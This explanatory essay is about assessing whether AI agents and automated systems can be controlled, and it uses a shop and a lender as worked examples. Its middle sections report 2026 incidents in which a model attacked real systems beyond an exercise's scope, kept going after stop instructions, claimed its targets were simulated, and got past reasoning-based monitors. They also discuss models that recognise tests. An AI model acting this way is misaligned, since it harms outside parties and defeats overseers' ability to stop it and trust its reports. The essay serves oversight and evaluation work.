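Nannini and colleagues want providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For assessing controllability, the inventory should also record who can block each action, how quickly, and what continues afterwards. The shop can test this by stopping the agent halfway through a return and checking every connected system, because a refund may still be queued or another program may restart the agent.

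A limit, like a stop, is more reliable if it does not depend on the model. The shop should therefore have the payment service reject any refund above €100 that no employee has approved, rather than only instructing the model to stay below that amount. Nannini and colleagues likewise want restrictions on an agent's access to be enforced outside the model.

They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, so providers had to work out for themselves how the general rules apply.

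### Will the agent stop when someone tells it to?

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four such incidents involving the company's Claude models. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target in a hacking exercise. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and then got into a security company's live database.

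Anthropic replayed this run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without the reminder. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three.

A direct order to stop might work better than a reminder about scope. But the decline suggests that testing an instruction only once, right before the agent acts, can make the agent look more obedient than it is. The shop should give its agent instructions at different points in a long task and check whether it still follows them several steps later.

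The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

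Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined what would have stopped the model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks regularly replace their history with a summary. The investigators edited such a summary and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The investigators note that an organisation would often put such an order in its instructions to the model, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

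The summaries also need testing. In the original run, they described real people as simulated, using words such as "persona". If the shop tells its agent at nine o'clock not to contact a certain customer, a tester should check that the instruction is still in the agent's summary at noon.

An organisation should therefore measure how often the agent obeys an instruction to stop, and separately test whether an external stop works when the agent disobeys. Testing the external stop doesn't require a misbehaving model. The shop can replace the agent with a simple program that ignores every message and keeps trying to issue refunds in a test account, then check whether staff can shut it out.

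### How far to trust the agent's own account

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to other copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but discounted it when it had a task to finish.

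The model's actions also diverged from its statements. In one replay, clearer evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

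Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in six of the seven models they compared. These models often continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. An agent's correct explanation of its limits in an interview is therefore poor evidence that it will respect them at work.

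Anthropic had to correct its conclusions for this reason. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

Automatic monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested several on records of its three main incidents. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. An assessor should therefore check whether a monitor still flags a harmful action when the agent gives an innocent explanation for it.

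The number of incidents an organisation reports also depends on how it searched. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

### Why a clean test may not carry over to real use

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. In 60% of runs, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

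The newer models appear to behave much better, but they also noted much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests better.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the test runs and misbehaves in a share *q* of the rest, then

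measured failure rate = (1 − *a*) × *q*

In real use there is no test to recognise, so the model would fail at rate *q*, its failure rate in tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, a measured rate of 1% would mean a real rate of 10%. Three hundred independent runs without a failure would normally support a failure rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. If only 30 of those runs went unrecognised as tests, that limit would rise to 9.5%.

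Nobody can measure *a* exactly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test. But when investigators asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of its conduct.

Recognising a simulation can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that concludes that its targets are not real may be more willing to attack them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. Its score is therefore hard to interpret, but dismissing it would be unwise, since the models in the real incidents had also written that their targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real.

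A model may also pass because it failed to find a way to do harm. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so it might do worse in an environment with fewer of them. Test reports should therefore record why an agent held back as well as how often.

Results also vary with the design of the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two groups of researchers used different scenarios and counted different actions, but an adopter who saw only the 1% result for Opus 5 would judge the model very differently from one who saw only the 30% result.

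Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Other organisations can therefore test their agents on tasks that cannot be completed within the agents' limits. The shop could have a test customer insist on a refund that the agent has no permission to give, and see whether the agent refuses, asks an employee or looks for a way round the restriction. After release, the shop should continue to check a sample of real cases, because those checks don't depend on the agent mistaking a test for real work.

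### What a 35-second halt shows

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

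OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room breaks down. This is good design because such a failure does not leave the model running unsupervised.

The 35-second figure shows that a research job can be stopped quickly once somebody has decided to stop it, but it covers only the last part of the time to intervene. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned behaviour there ran from 25 to 28 July before the security team noticed unusual data transfers, and the institute contained it within about an hour of discovery. A 35-second halt would have saved at most about an hour out of roughly three days.

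Deciding to stop an agent can take time too. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it expected teams to pause flagged activity if nobody had cleared it within 30 minutes. An agent as fast as the shop's would issue 300 refunds in that time and about six more during a 35-second halt. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has removed the human decision for one kind of fault, so a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

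An assessor would also want to know how many drills the 35-second figure is based on, whether any took longer, and how the system performs when many jobs have to stop at once. Halting a model's output does not undo what it has already done, and a program that the model started on another computer might keep running. Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the figure does not measure how quickly customers' agents can be stopped, and the shop would have to time this for its own agent.

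Monitoring that can trigger a halt also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. An organisation may be tempted to save money by monitoring fewer jobs, so an assessor should ask what share of jobs is monitored.

### Looking inside the model

If an agent's statements are unreliable, an organisation might hope to monitor its internal activity, the patterns of numbers that the model computes while it works. This is different from its written reasoning, which may leave things out.

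Anthropic used two tools in its investigation to interpret Mythos 5's internal activity. One translates the activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. The other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. But the translations can contain invented details, and the other tool produces only single words. Anthropic gave more weight to findings on which the tools agreed. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions even more, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

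Internal monitoring can therefore add to an assessment, but an assessment cannot rest on it alone. The organisation should test the monitor as it would test a human supervisor, by running it on known good and bad behaviour and reporting its hit rate and false-alarm rate. The monitor might be especially useful for detecting when a model has recognised a test but its output does not show this, although a tester would first need cases where it is known whether the model recognised the test. An adopter like the shop cannot do any of this itself, because it uses the model through a supplier's interface and never sees the internal activity.

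### Limits, approvals and grades of risk

The oldest way to supervise an agent is to have a person approve its actions. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so organisations usually select some. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above €100. If these make up one in 20 refunds, an employee has to check one every two minutes at busy times. Each check takes two minutes, so the employee has no extra time for a difficult case. The shop should measure how many wrong refunds employees catch at that pace before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

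Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents also need limits set in advance. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she would gain little from the agent. A periodic look at overall patterns would be too coarse to protect her commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. They propose that she write down rules, constraints and values before the agent starts, and specify when it must hand a matter to her. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and improves the instructions.

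This can go wrong in four ways, which Baum and colleagues call failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the shop, this could mean that nobody thought to limit the number of refunds per customer, a programmer entered the limit incorrectly, the agent broke it, or nobody noticed the breach in the logs. The distinction helps an assessor because each failure needs a different test and has a different person responsible for it.

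The proposal depends heavily on how the limits work. A cap of €3,000 an hour in the payment service limits the shop's loss even if nobody notices the fault, but a value such as "treat customers fairly" works only if the model interprets it well and acts on it. The 2026 incidents are a reason not to rely on the model to do so when the stakes are high. Baum and colleagues also want people to step in during the work when a condition for escalation is met, and see this oversight and advance limits as complementary.

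Grading oversight by risk combines these approaches. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took this line in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide published in January. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before actions that are high-stakes or irreversible. It also calls for testing, monitoring and training for users. For the shop, graded oversight might look like this:

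| Action | Supervision | What a test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No approval; the system logs each search | The agent cannot open the records of unrelated customers |
| Refund up to €100 | Automatic, with caps per order and per hour | The payment service rejects refunds above either cap |
| Refund above €100 | An employee approves | Employees reject planted errors at a normal pace of work |
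| Change a customer's bank details | The agent has no access | An attempt fails even when someone instructs the agent to make it |

Grading directs people's attention to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, which makes it the most practical of these approaches for a busy organisation. But somebody has to assign the grades correctly, and individually harmless actions can add up to a harmful result, as with the five refunds of €90. The grades should therefore reflect running totals and the agent's earlier actions. The agent should not grade its own actions, because a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation would also rate its actions as harmless.

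### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think that supervision cannot make the most independent agents acceptable. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They call a system fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code without human constraints. As an example of the danger, they cite an incident in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated a large Soviet missile attack. People found the error by checking other sources, but a system with full authority to respond might have started a war.

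One reply is that few useful agents are autonomous in this sense. Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" to mean carrying out many steps without confirmation, and regard a system that changes its own goals outside all external control as science fiction. The shop's agent issues refunds without approval, but within caps it cannot change. A ban on agents without constraints would still allow it, but it would be prohibited under a ban on agents that act without approval, which would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

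Another reply is that keeping a person involved does not always make a system safer. People often approve wrong outputs and sometimes overrule right ones, and in some tasks, such as blocking a cyberattack, waiting for approval could do more harm than an occasional mistake. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one against keeping the ability to stop the agent, which has few drawbacks while nobody uses it.

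The incidents of 2026 also make Mitchell and colleagues' position stronger than the first reply suggests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had meant to keep the models off the internet, so they were constrained on paper, but the restriction was not actually in place. Determining whether an agent is fully autonomous therefore depends partly on testing. If testers find no control that works without the agent's cooperation, the agent should not be deployed, whatever limits its documentation describes.

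## How are the findings combined into one judgement?

An assessor should first check whether the system meets every condition that its intended use depends on, and weigh the other findings only if it does. If the system cannot be stopped in time, good results elsewhere cannot make up for that. Organisations usually sum up an assessment as a score, a maturity level or an assurance case, and any of these can hide a failed condition.

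Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide credit applications around the clock. Four hours after each decision, the lender sends the applicant the result and pays out the loan if the system approved it. Staff can cancel the decision until then, so the time to harm is 240 minutes. The lender has planted faults, such as incomes in the wrong currency, and timed the response. By day, a monitoring program detects a fault in 40 minutes and an analyst judges the alarm in 15. One minute later, the system has halted and blocked every decision not yet sent, so the whole response takes 56 minutes. But nobody is on duty for nine hours, from 22:00 to 07:00.

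### What happens at night

The program still raises alarms at night, but nobody reads them before 07:00, so the system halts at 07:16 at the earliest.

| Fault starts | Alarm | System halts | Minutes from fault to halt | Within 240 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10:40 | 10:56 | 56 | Yes |
| 21:20 | 22:00 | 07:16 | 596 | No |
| 00:00 | 00:40 | 07:16 | 436 | No |
| 03:00 | 03:40 | 07:16 | 256 | No |
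| 04:00 | 04:40 | 07:16 | 196 | Yes |

Any fault that starts between 21:20 and 03:16, about a quarter of the day, does harm before anyone can stop it. The average response time over all possible starting times is 157 minutes, well below the 240 minutes a fault takes to do harm, so an assessor who compared only these two figures would pass the system. The assessor has to report the hours instead: staff can stop a detected fault in time by day, but not if it starts late in the evening or in the first half of the night.

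*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) suggests either slowing down a system that acts faster than its overseers can respond, or holding back its outputs until they catch up. The lender can hold back outputs without hiring night staff. The system would keep deciding applications overnight, but the lender wouldn't release the decisions until its staff had caught up.

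If this hold ended at 08:00, a halt at 07:16 would leave staff 44 minutes to spare. But if the night produced four alarms and the first three were false, an analyst who takes 15 minutes over each would not halt the system until 08:01, just after the wrong decisions had gone out. The lender should end the hold only when an analyst has cleared every alarm from the night. It should also enforce the hold in the program that sends messages and payments, so that a fault in the model cannot lift it.

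With this remedy, an applicant whose result was due at 22:00 waits more than nine hours longer and may borrow elsewhere on worse terms. The remedy also does nothing about faults that never raise an alarm.

### What a score leaves out

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for organisations that have no other way to put a number on their supervision:

coverage × detection × remediation

They do not define the three rates, but coverage is most naturally read as the share of faults that the organisation monitors for, detection as the share of those that it notices, and remediation as the share of noticed faults that it repairs. The lender's rates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Out of 1,000 faults, its monitoring covers 900 and detects 630 of these, and staff repair 504, about half of the total.

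The multiplication is valid only if each rate is conditional on the one before:

P(caught and repaired) = P(covered) × P(detected, if covered) × P(repaired, if covered and detected)

Suppose the lender had instead measured each rate on all kinds of fault, for example by telling staff about a fault and seeing whether they could repair it. Multiplying the rates would then give the right answer only by chance. If the same faults cause trouble at every stage, the lender catches and repairs as many as 70%. If different faults cause trouble at each stage, it catches and repairs only 40%, because 10% are not covered, another 30% are not detected and another 20% are not repaired.

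Even a correctly calculated product does not account for severity. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 faults would cost €1,000 each and the other ten would cost €500,000 each. If the lender repairs 504 small faults and none of the large ones, it prevents about 8% of the total loss. If it repairs all ten large faults and 494 small ones, it prevents about 92%. The score is 0.504 in both cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight as reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and this score covers only likelihood.

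The score also doesn't reflect how quickly faults are repaired, so a repair the next morning counts as much as one within the hour. If faults start evenly across the day and night and the three rates are the same at all hours, then without its overnight hold the lender repairs only about 38% of faults before they do harm.

Car makers had the same problem when they multiplied ratings. For many years they rated each way a part or process could fail from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three ratings. An article in Quality Digest compares two failures that both score 240. One can kill the customer but rarely escapes inspection (10 × 8 × 3), while the other is a minor annoyance that inspection almost never catches (3 × 8 × 10). The older method had a separate rule that the most severe failures needed attention whatever their total score. In 2019,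 the American and German industry associations replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight. They also ruled that human inspection cannot be given a detection rating better than six, however diligent the inspectors are.

Adding scores is no safer than multiplying them. Suppose the lender rates itself from 0 to 1 on five equally weighted points: response by day, response by night, monitoring, record-keeping and training. Without the hold, it might score 0 for response by night and 1 for everything else, averaging 0.8. A competitor scoring 0.75 on every point would rank lower despite having no comparable gap. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that such a pair of systems exists for any set of positive weights, so changing the weights cannot solve the problem.

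Lonkar's solution is a set of gates, which are limits that a system must meet individually before anyone looks at its total score. The process owner sets each limit before the test. A system passes a gate only if the upper end of the plausible range for its error rate is below the limit, so a small test with no errors may not be enough. Using several gates also means that each one needs a higher confidence level. If an assessor checks five gates at 95% confidence each, the chance of wrongly trusting at least one result could be as high as 25%. Checking each at 99% lowers this to at most 5%.

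Some scoring methods limit the total when a critical score is too low. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, takes a weighted average of ten scores but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. This is better than a plain average, but an agent that scores 30 for security avoids the cap. A reader who sees only the capped total also cannot tell which score triggered it.

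A score is still useful for deciding what to improve. Perfect coverage alone would raise the lender's product to 0.56, perfect remediation alone to 0.63 and perfect detection alone to 0.72. The lender should therefore start with detection, unless its worst faults are ones it does not monitor for.

### What a maturity level describes

A maturity level grades how an organisation goes about its work. Manheim and Homewood adapted their levels from the risk-mitigation part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model.

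At level 1, a team publishes nothing about how its controls work, and it either has not defined its risks or does not measure the controls. Manheim and Homewood regard such controls as "safety-washing", which gives false assurance and may do further harm. At level 2, the team publicises its methods, but it chose them with an incomplete view of the risks and they miss important ones. Level 3 requires a public and correct account of which method addresses which risk, though the team does not yet monitor every important risk. At level 4, the team also analyses trade-offs and publishes its documentation with the model, but it covers only some phases of development, or has no continuous monitoring and no scheduled reviews. At level 5, the team addresses all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed for similar systems. It publishes its methods before the system is used, even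 internally, and watches for new uses and changes.

These levels reward a team for being open and systematic, which makes it more likely to find its own mistakes. But they combine qualities that a team can have separately. A lender that truthfully publishes that nobody can stop its system at night has met part of level 3 despite lacking that control. Another lender may have an excellent overnight hold but remain near the lowest level because it publishes nothing, perhaps for fear of helping fraudsters. A level also describes a team and its methods, while a regulator usually has to decide about one system in one use.

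*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by grading process and outcome separately. Outside assessors interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then use a matrix of 41 topics, from the system's purpose to its monitoring in use, and rate the process and its outcome for each topic as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

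One of these topics is how the team responds if the model causes harm. The process is Basic if the team has considered some responses but not, for example, turning the model off. It is Intermediate if the team has considered turning off, rolling back or overriding the model in the most likely and most harmful situations. The outcome is Basic if the team has a rollback procedure but may not have tested it or assigned roles. An Intermediate outcome requires automated alerts, a tested procedure and defined roles.

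The assessors give each stage of the system's life, and then the whole system, one of four ratings:

1. The assessors had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

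The overall rating is that of the worst stage, so excellent data collection cannot make up for poor monitoring. An organisation that refuses to show its logs gets a 1, the lowest rating, because assessors do not assume that withheld evidence is favourable.

Even so, the lender could get a good rating while leaving the analyst role unfilled for nine hours each night. It has automated alerts, a tested halt and analysts with defined roles, which is roughly what an Intermediate outcome requires. If every other topic were also Intermediate or better, the overall rating would be a 4. A strict assessor might object that a role left unfilled for that long is not a defined role, but the criteria for this topic do not mention hours of duty or the time to harm. A worst-stage rule stops an average from hiding a failure only if one of the topics covers that failure.

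Kim and colleagues have tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed eleven people and learned that the firm had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. An employee using the housing tool had no way to get concrete information about its effects.

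Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the method after a short presentation. Most found it sound. Some expected assessors to reach different judgements, and one could not imagine any organisation from their own career submitting to it.

These results suggest that the interviews can uncover real problems. But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so the grading of outcomes remains largely untested. That grading is the more important half for controllability, because it would include how long a stop actually takes.

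### Recording each method

The lender has to state what each part of its supervision is for before anyone can judge the whole. Manheim and Homewood offer a seven-field schema for documenting every method of control or oversight. Here is an entry for the overnight hold.

| Field | What belongs there | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight / control | A name or brief description | Overnight hold on results and payments |
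| Time-scope and type | Whether the method works before, during or after operation, and what type it is | Rule set in advance (technical control); an analyst lifts the hold each morning |
| Purpose / risks mitigated | The risks from the organisation's risk register that the method addresses | Wrong decisions taking effect while nobody is on duty |
| Human involvement | What people do | Nobody at night; from 07:00, one analyst clears all alarms |
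| Feasibility conditions | Assumptions that must hold for the method to work | Results and payments leave only through the lender's own program; an analyst arrives every morning |
| Failure modes | How the method can fail or leave risks unaddressed | No alarm for the fault; an analyst wrongly clears an alarm; a partner firm shows results early |
| Review plan | How and when the organisation reviews the method | Planted fault at 21:20 every three months, and after any change to the sending program or staff hours |

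The field for feasibility conditions is the easiest to neglect, because an assumption can stop being true without anyone changing the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over. If the owner starts using the same car to transport children, that safeguard is gone. Similarly, the lender's hold would become useless if a price-comparison website started showing applicants their results immediately.

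The entry for purpose also helps the lender avoid overlooking risks that the hold doesn't cover. The hold applies only when nobody is on duty, so the lender needs a second entry for the analyst's response during the day. It may need a third for reviewing past decisions, which could find faults that raised no alarm. If a risk in the register appears in none of the entries, the lender has no supervision for it.

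The schema has no separate field for results. Manheim and Homewood write that an organisation should specify how fast a failure happens, how severe it is and how easily people can detect it, but none of the seven fields is for this information. A lender could therefore complete every field without measuring anything. The lender should add the time to harm, the severity of the harm and the latest test results, with dates. The entry for the analyst's response by day would then include "56 minutes against 240".

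### Building an assurance case

Completed schemas describe the methods but contain no argument that those methods are good enough. Manheim and Homewood hold that the organisation must make that argument itself, and an assurance case is one way to do so. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims in which the lower claims rest on concrete evidence, such as test results, and support the claim at the top.

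The top claim has to be narrow enough for someone to prove it wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim identify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority, and the criteria for acceptable risk. "Our lending system is controllable" identifies none of these. A better claim would be: "With the overnight hold in place, authorised staff can control version 3 of the system well enough for it to decide consumer loans of up to €5,000 without approval."

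The lender argues that if the first four claims below are true, staff will stop every detected fault in time, and that if the fifth is true, the harm from all other faults will be limited. It expects about ten faults a year. Before testing, it decided that no more than two of these may escape, meaning nobody catches and repairs them.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No decision takes effect within four hours or during the overnight hold | Logs of outgoing messages and payments | A comparison website may show results early |
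| The program detects the faults it can recognise within 40 minutes | Times for planted faults | Testers planted only faults they could think of |
| Analysts correctly judge an alarm within 15 minutes | Timed drills | Analysts knew when the drills would take place |
| The halt blocks all waiting decisions within a minute | Tests under heavy load | The halt runs on the same server as the monitoring program |
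| No more than two faults a year escape | Rates of coverage, detection and remediation | The measured rates imply about five |

Engineers call such doubts *defeaters*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes reasons to believe that a claim is false (rebutting defeaters) from reasons to doubt that it is true (undercutting defeaters). The measured rates rebut the lender's fifth claim. The announced drills only undercut the third, because analysts may respond just as fast to a drill they don't expect. The lender can settle the doubt about the third claim with an unannounced drill, but it can remove the rebutting defeater only by changing the system, the supervision or the claim.

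A doubt is easily lost once the person who raised it leaves. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each doubt. For the comparison website, the lender would note who raised the doubt and why, which part of the system it affects and how severe the harm could be. It would then record its response, perhaps a contract that forbids the website to show results early, and the risk that remains if the website breaks the contract. It would also name the event that reopens the question, such as a new partner. The cards draw on a review of 46 papers, but Gohar and colleagues have applied them in only two case studies, so it isn't yet known whether the cards lead to safer decisions.

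An assurance case can show a failed condition more clearly than a score or a level, because each condition has its own line. But the top claim is either true or false, so a reader cannot see how certain it is. Small doubts about each part also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a seven-component fragment of a case about cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the lender were 95% confident in each of its five claims, and the doubts were independent, it could be only 77% confident in all five together.

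Barrett and colleagues note that the result could be better if several different arguments support the same claim. But the arguments have to be independent. If the lender's logs, alarms and halt all depend on one server, three reassuring findings may provide little more evidence than one.

Such percentages also depend largely on judgement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who developed the method Barrett and colleagues used, argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. They would look separately at the support for the claim, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain. This is more useful to the lender than the figure of 77%, which does not show that one of the five claims is already false.

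A well-written case can also omit something the reader needs to know. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or pursue hidden goals. The reviewers objected that the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do in practice. They also objected to relying on tests of the product alone, without evidence about the processes and organisation around it. The lender's case would have the same flaw if it reported a halt within one minute but left out the staff rota.

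### When the answer is no

Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful supervision is not always possible. An assessment that can end only in "controllable" or "controllable with improvements" therefore assumes that control is achievable. The assessment must allow for "not controllable enough for this use" from the start and state the conditions that would lead to that judgement.

The lender meets those conditions. The overnight hold solves its timing problem, but with ten faults a year and a product of 0.504, about five still escape, and the lender's limit is two. Better monitoring alone cannot meet that limit, because even if the program detected every fault it covers, the product would be 0.72 and nearly three faults a year would escape.

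A second monitoring program would help less than the lender might hope. If two programs each miss 30% of faults and do so independently, both miss the same fault 9% of the time. But they may share a weakness, especially if they use the same model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, work this out for an AI system and the AI that audits it, and the same arithmetic applies to two monitors. If each misses a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

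share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, both programs miss 19.5% of faults. Detection therefore rises from 0.7 to about 0.8, not 0.91, and more than four faults a year still escape. To stay within its limit, the lender would have to improve at least two of the three rates. For example, keeping coverage at 0.9 and raising detection and remediation to 0.95 each would leave about 1.9 escaped faults a year.

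Under Lonkar's rule, a system that cannot satisfy all the constraints does not qualify for automatic processing, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the errors. The limit therefore cannot be raised to five. If it could, it would only describe whatever the system happened to achieve.

The lender can change the use instead. It could let the system decide only very small loans, where an escaped fault costs less, and justify a separate limit for them before testing again. Or it could have staff decide the applications about which the system is least certain. Lonkar gives a rule for when such a review is worth its cost. If the system is right with probability q, a review costs c, a wrong decision costs L, and staff still get a share r of reviewed cases wrong, then review pays when

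q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs €20, a wrong decision loses €1,000 and staff make errors in 3% of reviews, staff should review every application for which q is below 95%. The rule works only while the system estimates its own certainty accurately. If incomes arrive in the wrong currency, the system may be highly confident in every wrong decision, and none of them will reach a person. The lender would therefore have to plant faults again and count how many get past the review before claiming control over this narrower use.

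## When should a regulator believe an organisation's claim of control?

A regulator should believe a claim of control if its own tests support the claim, or if an organisation without control would lose more by making the claim than it could gain. Well-written documentation meets neither condition if any organisation can produce it with little effort.

Suppose a country's labour inspectorate must approve AI systems that screen job applications before employers may use them. One hundred companies want to apply. Seventy can stop their system before it sends out wrongful rejections and thirty cannot, but the inspectorate does not know which. Under the EU AI Act, providers of such systems assess themselves and need no approval, but the same reasoning applies because their own declaration lets them enter the market, as an approval would.

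### When evidence separates good companies from bad

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used the example of employers, who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his model, a degree is informative even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to complete. If everyone found it equally easy, employers would learn nothing from it.

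Suppose approval is worth €100,000 to each company, and the inspectorate asks for records of sixty stop drills. A company with a working stop can produce them for €40,000. A company without one would have to spend €140,000 staging the drills and forging matching logs. It would lose €40,000 by applying, so only companies with a working stop apply.

Then somebody starts selling a template that fills in convincing drill records, and the cost of faking falls to €60,000. All hundred companies now profit from applying, so a complete file adds nothing to what the inspectorate already knew, which is that 70% of them are controllable.

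A fine can restore the signal. If a company that fakes its records has a 20% chance of paying a €300,000 fine, faking costs another €60,000 on average. The total cost of faking is then €120,000, again more than approval is worth. The table gives each company's gain or loss from applying, in thousands of euros.

| Situation | Controllable company | Uncontrollable company |
|---|---|---|
| Drill records, no template | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 140 = −40 |
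| Template on sale | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Template, with a 20% chance of a fine of 300 for faking | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| The same, but inspectors fine honest companies just as often | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 120 = −20 |
| Template and fine for faking, but approval is worth 200 | 200 − 40 = 160 | 200 − 120 = 80 |

The signal works as long as

cost of honest evidence < value of approval < cost of faking + chance of a fine × fine

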